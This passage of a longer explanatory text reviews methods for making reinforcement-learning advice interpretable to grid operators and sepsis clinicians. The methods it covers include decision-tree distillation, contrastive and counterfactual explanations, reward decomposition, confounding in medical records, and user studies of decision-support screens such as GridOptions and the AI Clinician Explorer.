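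Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, found that explanations from distillation methods were often inconsistent with the agent's behaviour. Developers can try to make the simpler surrogate model match the network more closely, but if it matched perfectly, they would no longer need the network.

### Rudin's case for readable models

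Rudin concludes that people should use readable models from the start when the stakes are high. She argues that this does not require giving up accuracy, at least for data with meaningful variables such as blood pressure or line loading. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

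A readable model also shows what it leaves out. A doctor who can see that a rule ignores heart failure knows to allow for it herself. With a neural network, she can't easily tell whether the recommended dose takes it into account.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes Rudin's stricter proposal that no one should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. According to the survey, such a rule would nearly eliminate black boxes from high-stakes decisions. None of the AI Act's articles on transparency and oversight is that strict.

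The grid study partly supports Rudin, because the readable controller performed better than the network. But Dmitruka and Freivalds needed the network to produce the controller's training examples. Training a tree directly can be much harder. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues found that an older direct method scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts, while a three-node tree distilled from a network scored 200. Using a network in development and a tree in operation is consistent with Rudin's position, since she accepts black boxes as a way to explore a problem.

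### When a small tree is not enough

Rudin's examples are mostly predictions, while a grid controller or sepsis adviser has to choose a sequence of actions. The best policy for such a problem may have no simple structure. When Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network controlling a simulated running robot into a decision tree, the tree kept about 96 per cent of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to realistically read.

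*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023), a survey written with operators in mind, argues that whether a deep RL system has to be readable by design may depend on the field and the conditions of use, but that developers should not assume readability reduces accuracy. Testing that assumption means training a good decision tree and a good network for the same task and comparing them in closed loop, and a test on 14 substations cannot settle the question for a national grid.

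One way to shrink a decision tree is to use an oblique tree, which tests a weighted sum of measurements at each split, such as whether 0.6 times the voltage at one substation plus 0.4 times the voltage at another is below a threshold. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a rule that depends on a combination. The oblique tree is shorter, but each test is harder to interpret.

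Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to emergency load shedding, in which operators disconnect some customers to stop voltage from collapsing. They reported that their oblique tree performed better than both the deep RL controller and an ordinary tree. They proposed the tree both as an explanation for grid operators and as a replacement for the network on small field devices. Good control performance justifies only the replacement, so the explanation needs different evidence. A related patent application from Wuhan University, *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022), describes tests on a 39-node grid. It measures agreement with the teacher, control performance and complexity separately, so that a company can choose how to balance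 them.

Another approach keeps the network for details and uses readable rules for the larger choices. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) does this in the video game Seaquest, where a few rules select among neural skills. Each decision takes 2.5 to 3 checks on average, compared with 23.56 for a system whose rules choose every action. On a grid, the engineer might see from such rules that the system had decided to reconfigure a substation, but a network would still choose the configuration, which could be the part she most needs to check.

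### Readable rules for patients

Doctors already use readable treatment policies. The traditional standard for sepsis amounts to a small decision tree. If blood pressure is too low, the doctor gives up to 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, then starts a vasopressor if the pressure is still low. The patient in the sepsis case, at 70 kg, has received two litres, which is just short of the limit, so the next step would be more fluid, but if the patient weighed 66 kg, the same two litres would exceed the limit and the next step would be a vasopressor.

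A doctor can see at once how close this decision is to the rule's cutoff of 30 mL per kilogram, and that it depends on a body weight someone may have estimated. But the sudden change of advice at the cutoff has no medical basis, since a patient's needs don't change at exactly that point. A neural network can change its recommendation more gradually, though the doctor can't see where or why it changes.

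*POETREE* (2022) also learns clinical trees from data. The trees adapt to each patient over time, and the paper gives examples from people being assessed for memory problems. The researchers started one tree from a published diagnostic pathway, which would let doctors compare the learned rules with familiar ones. They asked five practising physicians how interpretable they found different kinds of policy, without saying which was their own. The physicians' opinions help with choosing a format but don't show whether a doctor would notice a dangerous rule in a tree.

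*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) looks for good policies for allocating scarce ventilators, with each policy limited to one decision tree per decision period. Some of the trees give a probability for each action instead of a single answer, which in triage would mean a lottery among patients in the same group. An ethics committee could read such a rule and object to it before the hospital used it, which would be much harder with a neural network.

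### How much of a tree can an operator check?

The engineer in the grid case has eight minutes to decide. With the tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds built, she would have to follow at most 18 questions to reach a recommendation, which would take a minute and a half at five seconds each. A computer can follow the questions without error, but she would still have the harder task of judging whether the rule makes sense this afternoon. The engineer who approves the tree in advance would have to read all 99 questions and 100 leaves.

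Rudin and *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* both refer to the idea that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. That figure comes from research on short-term memory, and an engineer with a decision tree's questions on her screen doesn't have to memorise them. The figure is a reasonable argument against long rules, but it doesn't set a maximum size for a tree.

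*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments in which almost any added complexity in an explanation slowed readers down. Extra lines of text and new concepts had a much larger effect than repeated variables. A decision tree that reuses a few line loadings may therefore be easier to use than one of the same size that keeps introducing new measurements.

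The inputs also need names that operators recognise. One of Qian and colleagues' trees for the video game Ms. Pac-Man first checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A neural network calculated that feature from the screen image, and it has no obvious meaning in the game.

Decision trees help people predict what a system will do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested this with 231 people recruited online. Those who saw a tree predicted about one more decision correctly than those who read a text description. But participants rated one version of the text more useful than the tree, so asking operators which format they prefer could lead developers to choose the less informative one. In a user study in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people also predicted a tree's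 output more accurately than a neural network's, and checked it faster. A written paragraph with the same content worked about as well as the diagram.

These studies tested whether people could follow a rule, which is easier than noticing that a rule is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) comes closer to testing whether people notice errors, though it used text and image explanations in a clinical setting instead of trees. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and images combined. They spent no more time on cases with incorrect explanations than on cases with correct ones. If doctors read trees the same way, they might not pause at a bad rule, even in a short tree.

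## How can a system explain why it chose one action over another?

A decision tree shows which tests led to an action. But an engineer who would have cut the wind farm's output wants to know why the system chose to reconfigure the substation instead. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one action over a named alternative.

### Why people ask for contrasts

According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, most "why" questions contain a hidden comparison. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason for both. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

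The same thing can go wrong in the grid case. "Because the line will overload at 14:13" explains why the system chose to reconfigure the substation rather than do nothing. It doesn't explain why the system chose this over cutting wind, because both actions relieve the line. A useful answer has to cite a difference between the two, such as their cost. It can leave out everything they have in common, which makes a contrast easier to explain than a whole decision. Miller points out that giving two complete explanations side by side loses this advantage.

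*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 15 people watched plans from an automated planner and asked 168 questions about them. The researchers classed 89.9 per cent as contrastive. That figure depends partly on their interpretation, because 75 questions asked only why an action was in the plan, and the researchers assumed that the foil, or implied alternative, was leaving the action out. Some philosophers doubt that every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that people ask for contrasts mainly when something surprises them, which is probably when an operator most needs an explanation.

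People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask "why", so the system may have to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 people 15 short stories. One group chose what a questioner had meant by a "why" question. Their choices correlated more strongly with what another group thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what was most similar to the actual event (0.62) or what people had expected beforehand (0.58). Language models were less reliable at identifying the foil. With three options per story, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and Qwen2.5-7B in five, no better than guessing. Letting the operator pick the alternative is safer than having the system guess it.

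### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice by showing how much each part of the reward contributed to it. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer splits the reward into meaningful parts before training starts. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe the next steps. After each action the agent receives a separate reward for each part, and it learns a separate action value for each. The total is their sum:

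$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

where *c* stands for a part of the reward, such as cost. The system picks the action with the highest total, so the parts are the numbers it actually used. Feature attributions lack this guarantee because developers calculate them afterwards.

In the grid case, the values of 62 and 58 might divide like this:

| Part of the reward | Reconfigure substation | Cut wind | Difference |
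|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| Cost | −2 | −14 | +12 |
| Switching | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 62 | 58 | +4 |

Reconfiguring scores 4 points higher because it gains 12 points on cost but loses 2 on security and 6 on switching. The engineer can see from this breakdown, but not from the totals, that the system recommended the slightly less secure action because it is cheaper.

The operator could rightly choose to cut wind instead. If she tripled the weight on security, the two actions would tie at 202, and any greater weight would favor cutting wind. A smaller change in the switching penalty would also favor it. For example, if the substation had an old circuit breaker, she might think the penalty for operating it should be more than 10 points instead of 6. These calculations change only the present choice, because the values still assume that the system will follow its original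 policy afterwards.

The parts must all be calculated for the same future behaviour. If the cost value assumed that the system would minimise cost from then on, while the security value assumed that it would maximise security, the table would add up values from two futures that could not both happen. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes updating each part individually, which leaves it unclear whether its parts meet this condition. An engineer who approves such a system should ask whether the system's parts meet it.

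Reward decomposition suits power grids better than it suits the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis system. Marzari and colleagues' grid reward already has three terms, but the AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient survives, so there is nothing to split. A hospital could add rewards for avoiding kidney damage or fluid in the lungs, but training with them would produce a different policy.

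### What people learned from the parts

Anderson and colleagues tested the method on 124 people without AI training, using a simple strategy game. Each person saw bars for the parts of the reward, saliency maps, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw neither.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's values. They showed large expected losses from harming friendly units, even for moves against enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no other choice. The agent had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves, and the values still included the expected effects of such moves after it had stopped making them. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. A grid system trained in the same way might overestimate the danger of an action because its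 values include the effects of later random switching that won't happen, and the bars would accurately show that mistaken estimate.

More information did not always help participants predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, the same time the engineer has in the grid case. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

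Septon and colleagues asked 127 people to judge simulated drivers and 159 to judge agents playing Pacman. Participants had to work out which of two rewards, such as speed or changing lanes, each agent prioritized. The bars improved their answers in both experiments but did not clearly increase their confidence or satisfaction. However, the bars nearly show the answer to this question, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the method too well. The engineer has to decide whether the system's priorities are right for this afternoon, which is harder.

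### Simulating both actions

A simulation can show the engineer the futures that the values in the table summarise. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a tool that does this for a simulated car. It runs the chosen action, then returns to the same starting point and forces the car to take its second-best action instead. After that first action, the policy controls the car in both runs, and the viewer sees the two cars move apart over seven steps. On a Grid2Op grid, seven steps would cover 35 minutes.

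Suppose in the grid case the overloaded line falls to 0.88 by 14:30 after either action. Reconfiguring the substation also raises a neighbouring line from 0.80 to 0.93, while cutting wind leaves it at 0.80 but loses 40 megawatts of output. This comparison shows the engineer how the outcomes differ, and probably why reconfiguring scores 2 points less for security. She can check both predictions in her own simulator and judge them in units she uses every day.

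COViz forces only the first action, a weakness that would matter on a grid. After cutting wind, the policy might reconfigure the substation five minutes later anyway, making the two futures almost identical. The engineer would think she was comparing two remedies when she was comparing one remedy with a slightly delayed version of it. Amitai and colleagues saw this happen in some driving situations and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

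Krarup and colleagues offer a more flexible solution for planning software. Their tool turns the user's question into a constraint, makes a new plan that satisfies it and shows how the two plans differ. The engineer could ask for the best plan that leaves the substation alone until 15:00, then add further constraints. She could also compare the advice with her own idea, even if it was not the system's second choice. A trained policy would need a planner or search method to do the same, because it only chooses the next action.

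Amitai and colleagues also tested whether people learned more from simulated outcomes, reward bars or both. The participants, recruited online, had to identify what each simulated driver prioritised:

| What participants saw | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips without an explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Simulated outcomes | 42% | 40% |
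| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination worked best, perhaps because the bars showed the reasons for a choice and the simulation showed its effects. But 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last, and some found it confusing. All 49 saw it after the other two formats, so practice may have improved their scores with it. The first study avoided this problem because each person saw only one format.

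### Why the comparison is harder for a patient

A power-flow model uses physics to calculate the effect of a switching action. Its inputs are the layout of the network's connections, the electrical properties of the lines, and the amount of power entering and leaving at each point. It can therefore predict the result of an action that nobody has tried on that grid. A wrong wind forecast or an unrecorded outage will make the prediction wrong, but an engineer can correct the input and rerun the model.

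No equally accurate model exists for a patient, so developers have to estimate the effect of a vasopressor from past records. Doctors treated sicker patients differently, so differences in outcomes may come from the illness or the drug, a problem called confounding.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 people like the one in the patient case, with low blood pressure after two litres of fluid. Half were sicker than the rest, and doctors gave most of the sicker half a vasopressor:

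| Patients | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths with more fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less sick | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

If the patients within each half were otherwise alike, the vasopressor reduced mortality by 10 percentage points in both. Yet a system that ignored severity would predict 34 per cent mortality with a vasopressor and 26 per cent with more fluid. If the screen showed these figures beside the advice to start a vasopressor, the doctor would have good reason to reject the advice, even though it was correct.

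Developers can correct for severity if the records contain it. Averaging the two halves equally gives 25 per cent mortality with a vasopressor and 35 per cent with fluid. But doctors also judge severity from signs that may never reach the record, such as mottled skin, and reanalysing the records cannot fully correct for what they omit. Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. If doctors withhold vasopressors from patients they expect to die regardless of treatment, those deaths will raise the mortality recorded for fluid. A trial that assigns treatments at random avoids both errors, because the doctor's judgment no longer determines who gets which treatment.

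This problem has probably affected real systems. Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, note that earlier work on sepsis recommended lower doses for sicker patients. They trace this to doctors giving the sickest patients high doses. These patients died more often, and the records contained few equally sick patients on minimal doses for comparison.

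A simulated future for a patient therefore needs a different label from a simulated future for a grid. The patient's label can read "Similar patients who received a vasopressor had 34 per cent mortality", which describes the records. The records in this example do not support "This patient's risk with a vasopressor is 34 per cent", which is a claim about cause and effect.

### The smallest change that would alter the advice

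Another way to explain a choice is to ask what would have to be different for the system to choose something else. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman in which the agent takes a detour to a pill but would take the shortest path if a ghost were not there. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not simply failed to find the shortest path.

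The altered situation is called a counterfactual state. To find one, a developer looks for the state *s′* that is closest to the real state *s* but leads the policy π to a different action *a′*:

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

Here *d* measures the size of the change. A change of 1 mmHg in blood pressure is trivial, but a change of 1 mmol/L in lactate is not. Unless developers scale the measurements sensibly, which change counts as "smallest" may depend on the units.

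In the grid case, the explanation might be, "If the forecast wind were 10 per cent weaker, the system would recommend doing nothing." The engineer can compare that margin with the usual forecast error. If forecasts are often wrong by 10 per cent, the advice could easily change, and she may prefer to wait for the 14:05 update if she can accept losing the wind option.

The altered state must also be possible, so a developer cannot lower one line's loading without changing the flows linked to it. The developer should instead change something that could vary independently, such as wind or demand, and recalculate all the flows.

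Medical measurements are linked too. If a patient's blood pressure is 80 over 47, the mean pressure is about 58, which is roughly the lower figure plus a third of the gap between the two. A counterfactual that raised the mean to 66 and left the other two figures unchanged would describe an impossible patient, whereas a pressure of 90 over 54 would be consistent with that mean. The usefulness of a counterfactual also depends on its purpose. "If the patient were 20 years younger" describes a possible person and could reveal that age influenced the advice, but it doesn't give the doctor a treatment target.

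Huber and colleagues train a neural network to alter game screens so that they look realistic, lead the agent to the desired action, and contain few unnecessary changes. Their method did better than the one earlier method for such agents on several computational measures, and it helped participants most in analysing the agents' strategies. But a generated power grid state could look realistic and still violate the power-flow equations, so developers would need to check each one with a power-flow calculation. They should also run the agent's real policy on each state, because the network trains against an approximation of the agent's choices.

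A counterfactual explanation can be faithful to the system even when the training data are confounded. "If the pressure were 66, the system would recommend fluid" describes the system's behavior, and anyone with access to the policy can test it in seconds. It doesn't predict what fluid would do for the patient. A doctor could therefore receive an accurate account of when the advice would change, even if the policy had learned a mistaken link between treatment and outcome from its records.

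### Asking for a particular outcome

The medical decision transformer, which Abdul Rahman and colleagues developed for sepsis, lets the clinician change the goal instead of the patient's measurements. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. This one learns to predict the next dose in a patient's record from earlier measurements and treatments. During training, its inputs also include whether the patient survived and how severe the illness was four hours later. For recommendations, the developers set the outcome to survival, and the clinician can specify the severity she wants to reach.

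The severity targets come from SAPS2, a standard intensive care score in which higher numbers mean a sicker patient. The developers split it into seven parts, including the heart and circulation, lungs, kidneys and liver. In the patient case, a doctor could request a better circulation score and see whether the system recommends more vasopressor. She could then request a better lung score and compare the doses. This would suit doctors like the fellows Sivaraman and colleagues studied, who disagreed about which outcome mattered most.

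Requesting an outcome doesn't mean that the recommended dose will produce it, because the system has learned which doses accompanied survival rather than which doses improve it. In the less sick half of the 200 patients, 82 survived, of whom 64 had received more fluid. A system trained on these records and set to survival would therefore give fluid a probability of 78 per cent, even though the vasopressor halved mortality. The doctors had chosen fluid for 80 per cent of the patients in this half, so requesting survival would hardly change the advice.

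Abdul Rahman and colleagues found that their system mostly followed doctors' practice, although it gave less fluid on average. They attribute the similarity to the high survival rate in their data, which was over 91 per cent. They reasonably consider close agreement desirable as a precaution, but it also limits how much the system could improve on doctors' practice.

They trained and tested the system on records of 19,633 patients from MIMIC-III, the database that the AI Clinician also used. To estimate the effects of its doses, they trained a second network to predict each patient's next measurements, then ran the two networks together for ten steps, covering 40 hours of treatment. The average severity score at the end was 40.31, compared with 40.38 for a version without the severity targets and 40.50 for a network that imitated doctors. These gaps are larger than the variation between training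 runs but tiny on a scale that runs to 163. For the sickest patients, the version without targets did better than the full system, scoring 40.06 compared with 40.35.

The researchers also used three statistical methods to estimate the policy's value from the records. Their system came first on two, and a conventional offline RL method came first on the third. But all of these estimates, including those from the patient simulator, come from records of treatments that doctors chose. If unrecorded differences in how sick patients were distorted the data, they could distort the policy and its evaluation in the same direction.

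The evaluation did not test the feature intended for clinicians, because no doctor set a target. The researchers instead used a simple rule that lowered the severity targets at each step. They found that targets for the liver and blood had the most positive effect, but for some patients they saw no benefit from the targets. In a direct test, doctors would set their own targets for the same cases, and researchers would check whether the doses changed in medically sensible ways and whether the doctors noticed when a target was unattainable.

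## What should the operator's screen show?

The engineer in the grid case must decide by 14:08, so she needs a display that helps her act now and shows only a few of the explanations that developers could give her. A colleague deciding whether to approve the same system may have weeks, and needs a display that helps them learn how the policy behaves.

### Learning how a policy behaves

Nobody can inspect every state a policy might meet, so a display for learning has to be selective. One approach is to replay short episodes around the moments when the choice of action mattered most. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, rank states by a measure called criticality, which could pick out such moments:

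$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *N* is the number of available actions, so criticality is the value of the best action minus the average value of all actions. In the grid case it is 62 minus 53.7, or 8.3. In a quiet hour with action values of 62, 61 and 60, it is only 1.

Criticality can miss a dangerous state when it is measured as the best action's value minus the average. Suppose a grid has 219 possible actions, of which 218 are worth 60 and one is worth 0 because it causes a blackout. The criticality is only 0.27. Subtracting the worst action's value instead of the average, as the VIPER method does when it picks training examples, gives 60. Any selection of critical moments also leaves out ordinary hours, so it would not show an engineer how often the policy switches lines when nothing is wrong.

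Septon and colleagues combined summaries of this kind with reward bars. The bars were more useful for identifying an agent's priorities, but the summaries also helped when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

Mishra and colleagues' tool, PolicyExplainer, also draws a map of states. Each dot is a state, its colour shows the action the policy takes there, and states with similar measurements appear close together. On a map from a simulated HIV treatment problem, an HIV researcher saw clusters in which similar patients received the same drugs, and one state that stood apart. An engineer could use such a map to look for places where a grid policy switches abruptly between actions. She would need to check the original measurements, because reducing them to two dimensions distorts some distances.

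A user can also click on the display to ask three kinds of question. PolicyExplainer answers them with a decision tree that imitates the policy:

- **Why this action?** The tool shows the conditions on the tree's path to that action.
- **Why not another action?** It finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
- **When does the policy take this action?** It shows the three rules that cover the most states.

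The tree agreed with the policy at least 99 per cent of the time, but only because the researchers fitted it to every state in the tool. For the HIV problem, they first reduced a continuous range of states to 568. Nobody could list every state of a national grid, so a tree for one would have to handle states it was not fitted to.

In one demonstration, a simulated robot can carry two boxes but always delivers one before picking up the next. A user who asks why it went past a box learns that it picks one up only when it is carrying nothing. An engineer might discover in the same way that a grid policy never reconfigures two substations at once, but she would still have to ask the developers whether they intended that.

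Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, compared PolicyExplainer's visual explanations with written ones. All ten preferred the visual explanations and rated them much easier to understand. Some gave up on the text, which listed every condition at once. A visual answer took them about 40 to 59 seconds on average, which is fine for a review but long for someone with eight minutes to decide. Three HIV researchers also found the tool easy to use, though one suggested showing confidence instead of Q-values. The study measured how well people felt they understood the policy, but not whether they could predict its next action or recognise a bad one.

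### GridOptions in the control room

GridOptions, TenneT's decision-support tool, is a display that helps its users choose actions, usually for problems that are still hours away. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it recommends topology changes to relieve congestion later the same day or on the next. It uses multi-objective optimisation instead of RL, searching for strategies that do well on several criteria and keeping a varied set of good ones. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), results from the tool show that even simple strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

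The screen shows the operator evidence for and against each strategy, and she chooses one. Miller named this approach evaluative AI in 2023. Its supporters expect people to use more of their own expertise when they weigh several options than when they can only accept or reject a single recommendation.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded the path that operators take through GridOptions:

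1. The operator chooses the day and the source of the grid data.
2. She looks at an overview table of the default strategy and finds the congested hours.
3. She opens a detailed table to see which grid elements are overloaded, and how badly.
4. If the grid needs a remedy, she adds the tool's proposed strategies to the overview table and picks the best.
5. She opens the detailed table again to check the loadings under that strategy.
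6. She opens a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to operate.

This order lets her form her own view of the problem before she sees any remedy, which might reduce over-reliance. But after she has chosen the data, every click only opens results that the tool has already calculated. She cannot enter her own plan and compare it with the others.

In the evaluation, all eight senior operators who use GridOptions worked through 11 small tasks, one operator at a time, in the control room. Four completed them all without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed. Three operators then did a second session with freer tasks. The researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results in the first session.

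Usability scored 91.7 out of 100 and workload scored zero, but both figures come from only those three operators. The zero workload probably reflects calm test sessions more than the tool, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a stressful situation might give other results. All eight operators answered the questionnaire on trust in AI tools, and their scores averaged a moderate 69.2. They had little experience with such tools, were neutral about relying on them, and differed in how much transparency they felt they needed.

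No operator received poor advice during the evaluation, so the results show that operators can find their way through GridOptions, but not that they would notice a bad strategy in it. Viebahn was first author on both the evaluation and the paper that presented the tool, so an independent test would be useful.

A deep RL system could supply the strategies for a similar screen. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes using RL to produce day-ahead plans with different trade-offs between objectives. The tables of loadings could stay as they are, because they come from a power-flow calculation whichever method generated the plan.

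### The AI Clinician Explorer

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*) built a comparable screen for sepsis, the AI Clinician Explorer. It displays advice from the AI Clinician, which they retrained on newer records from 18,143 patients.

The full version is partly for learning. Users can search for past patients by age, illness or outcome, or find moments when doctors gave fluid but the system would have recommended a vasopressor. Two five-by-five grids show the estimated value of each combination of doses and how often doctors chose it. The grids showed that the system often gives several treatments similar values, so the researchers tried showing more than one treatment.

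They then tested a simpler version with 24 intensive care clinicians. Each made decisions for four real patients while thinking aloud. One side of the screen showed measurements and past treatments, with trends as line charts and abnormal values in red. The other side changed from patient to patient, in a fixed order:

1. no AI advice;
2. a sentence with the recommended doses;
3. the sentence and a chart of the five measurements that did most to determine the patient's "state", the group of similar cases to which the system had assigned the patient;
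4. the sentence and a chart of five treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often doctors had chosen them.

The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the advice differed from what most doctors had done.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw the sentence alone. They also rated it 0.83 points more useful with the chart. But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between displays. The explanations may have made the AI seem more helpful without making clinicians surer of their decisions.

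The explanations did not noticeably change what they did either. Clinicians chose the same combination as the AI about 42 per cent of the time with any of the three AI displays, compared with 33 per cent when they saw no advice. Agreement with the usual choice of senior doctors fell from 63 to 50 per cent. Yet of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice after AI advice, only six fully matched the AI. Many of the others were compromises. These differences were not statistically significant, but the transcripts help to explain them:

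| Response to the advice | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | Relied on their own assessment every time |
| Negotiated | 12 | Took up some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Considered it | 3 | Either followed it or overrode it, depending on how sure they were |
| Trusted it | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The negotiators accepted the advice on fluid or vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. One doctor did not object to a small vasopressor dose but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. In another 18 decisions, the advice had no influence. Seniority did not explain the pattern, since both clinicians who always accepted at least part of the advice were senior doctors. Nobody knows which choices were best for these patients, so the study cannot show whether negotiating improved care.

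The chart of measurements also failed to explain why the system recommended a treatment for a group of patients. Its SHAP scores came from separate models that Sivaraman and colleagues trained to predict which group a patient belonged to, so it explained only why the patient was in that group. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the advice. A heading such as "Why this patient resembles these past cases" would at least have avoided implying that the chart explained the recommendation.

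### Tasks instead of alarms

GridOptions and the AI Clinician Explorer each deal with one kind of decision, but a grid engineer works with dozens of screens at once. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a design thesis at TenneT, describes operators who have to gather information from scattered tools under growing pressure. Another window for AI advice could make this worse.

Hypervision is a proposal to organise the control room's information by tasks. In a conventional system, a line overload, a changed wind forecast and a delayed repair might produce three alarms in three programs, and the engineer has to work out that they belong together. With hypervision, she would see one task. As Marot and colleagues describe it, a task should contain:

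- the problem, its priority and the time left to solve it;
- its probable cause, related events and the people involved;
- possible actions and their expected effects;
- the decision, once someone has made it.

The operator could set a task aside, return to it later or hand it to a colleague. She could also create tasks and reorder them, which matters because an automatic ranking might repeatedly put the wrong problem first. In the example with possible incidents at 8:30 and 9:00, showing the two tasks and their deadlines side by side would make the conflict visible. Marot and colleagues present hypervision as a concept and did not test it with users.

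InteractiveAI, an open-source interface, applies some of these ideas. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, shows its four main parts: a live view of the network with zoom, a timeline of events, notifications about risks, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. The interface is part of a larger package, also called AINETUS, which includes RL agents and connects to Grid2Op. The AI4REALNET project planned to bring the components together at RTE in April 2026.

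The benefits of InteractiveAI for dispatchers, the engineers who run the grid in real time, remain unproven. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the project up to September 2025, describes plans to measure workload and trust with InteractiveAI but gives no findings from operators. The summary of a September 2026 talk about the package (LF Energy, 2026) covers its components but doesn't mention a trial.

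### One recommendation or several?

A single recommendation is quick to read but gives little help to an operator who disagrees with it. The clinicians tended to negotiate, which is a reason to show several options. A doctor who rejects the recommended dose can then see how the system rates a smaller one. Some clinicians found this comparison especially persuasive.

Showing several options can also make a decision feel harder. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with the chart of five treatments than with no AI. They may have noticed real difficulties they would otherwise have missed, or the chart may have been tiring. This is hard to judge because the chart always came with the last patient.

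The right number of plans to show probably depends on the time available. In their design study on human-AI teaming, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos listened to operators thinking aloud in TenneT's control room. They concluded that operators need one workable plan in real time, a set of plans for later in the day, and separate plans for different weather forecasts a day ahead. Their prototype builds on GridOptions and would let operators fix part of a plan and ask for a new calculation. They have not yet reported testing it.

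A list of options can also influence the operator's choice. The study of reasoning cues suggested that merely mentioning a treatment can lead doctors to consider it, and ranking an action first effectively recommends it. If two actions have close values, such as 62 and 58, the screen should show that the system rates them almost equally.

### Detail by default or on demand?

Operators differed in their views on transparency, which is a reason to show detail on demand and let each person open as much as she needs. GridOptions works this way, and operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. In the PolicyExplainer study, some students gave up on long texts, which is another reason not to show everything at once.

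Explanations sometimes slowed down clinicians who ignored the AI's advice and made them less confident, without affecting their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing more or less detail depending on how sure the clinician is, or on how far she and the AI disagree. But many participants said they would want to review the advice for every decision once they trusted it, so hiding it whenever they agreed with the AI would not suit them.

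If details appear only on demand, an operator under pressure may never open the panel that would have changed her mind. The screen should therefore show from the start anything that could rule out an option, such as its deadline, a new overload elsewhere or a missing measurement. The reasons for the system's recommendation can appear on demand. This is a design judgement, because neither the GridOptions evaluation nor the sepsis study compared showing details from the start with showing them on demand.

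### A screen for the grid case

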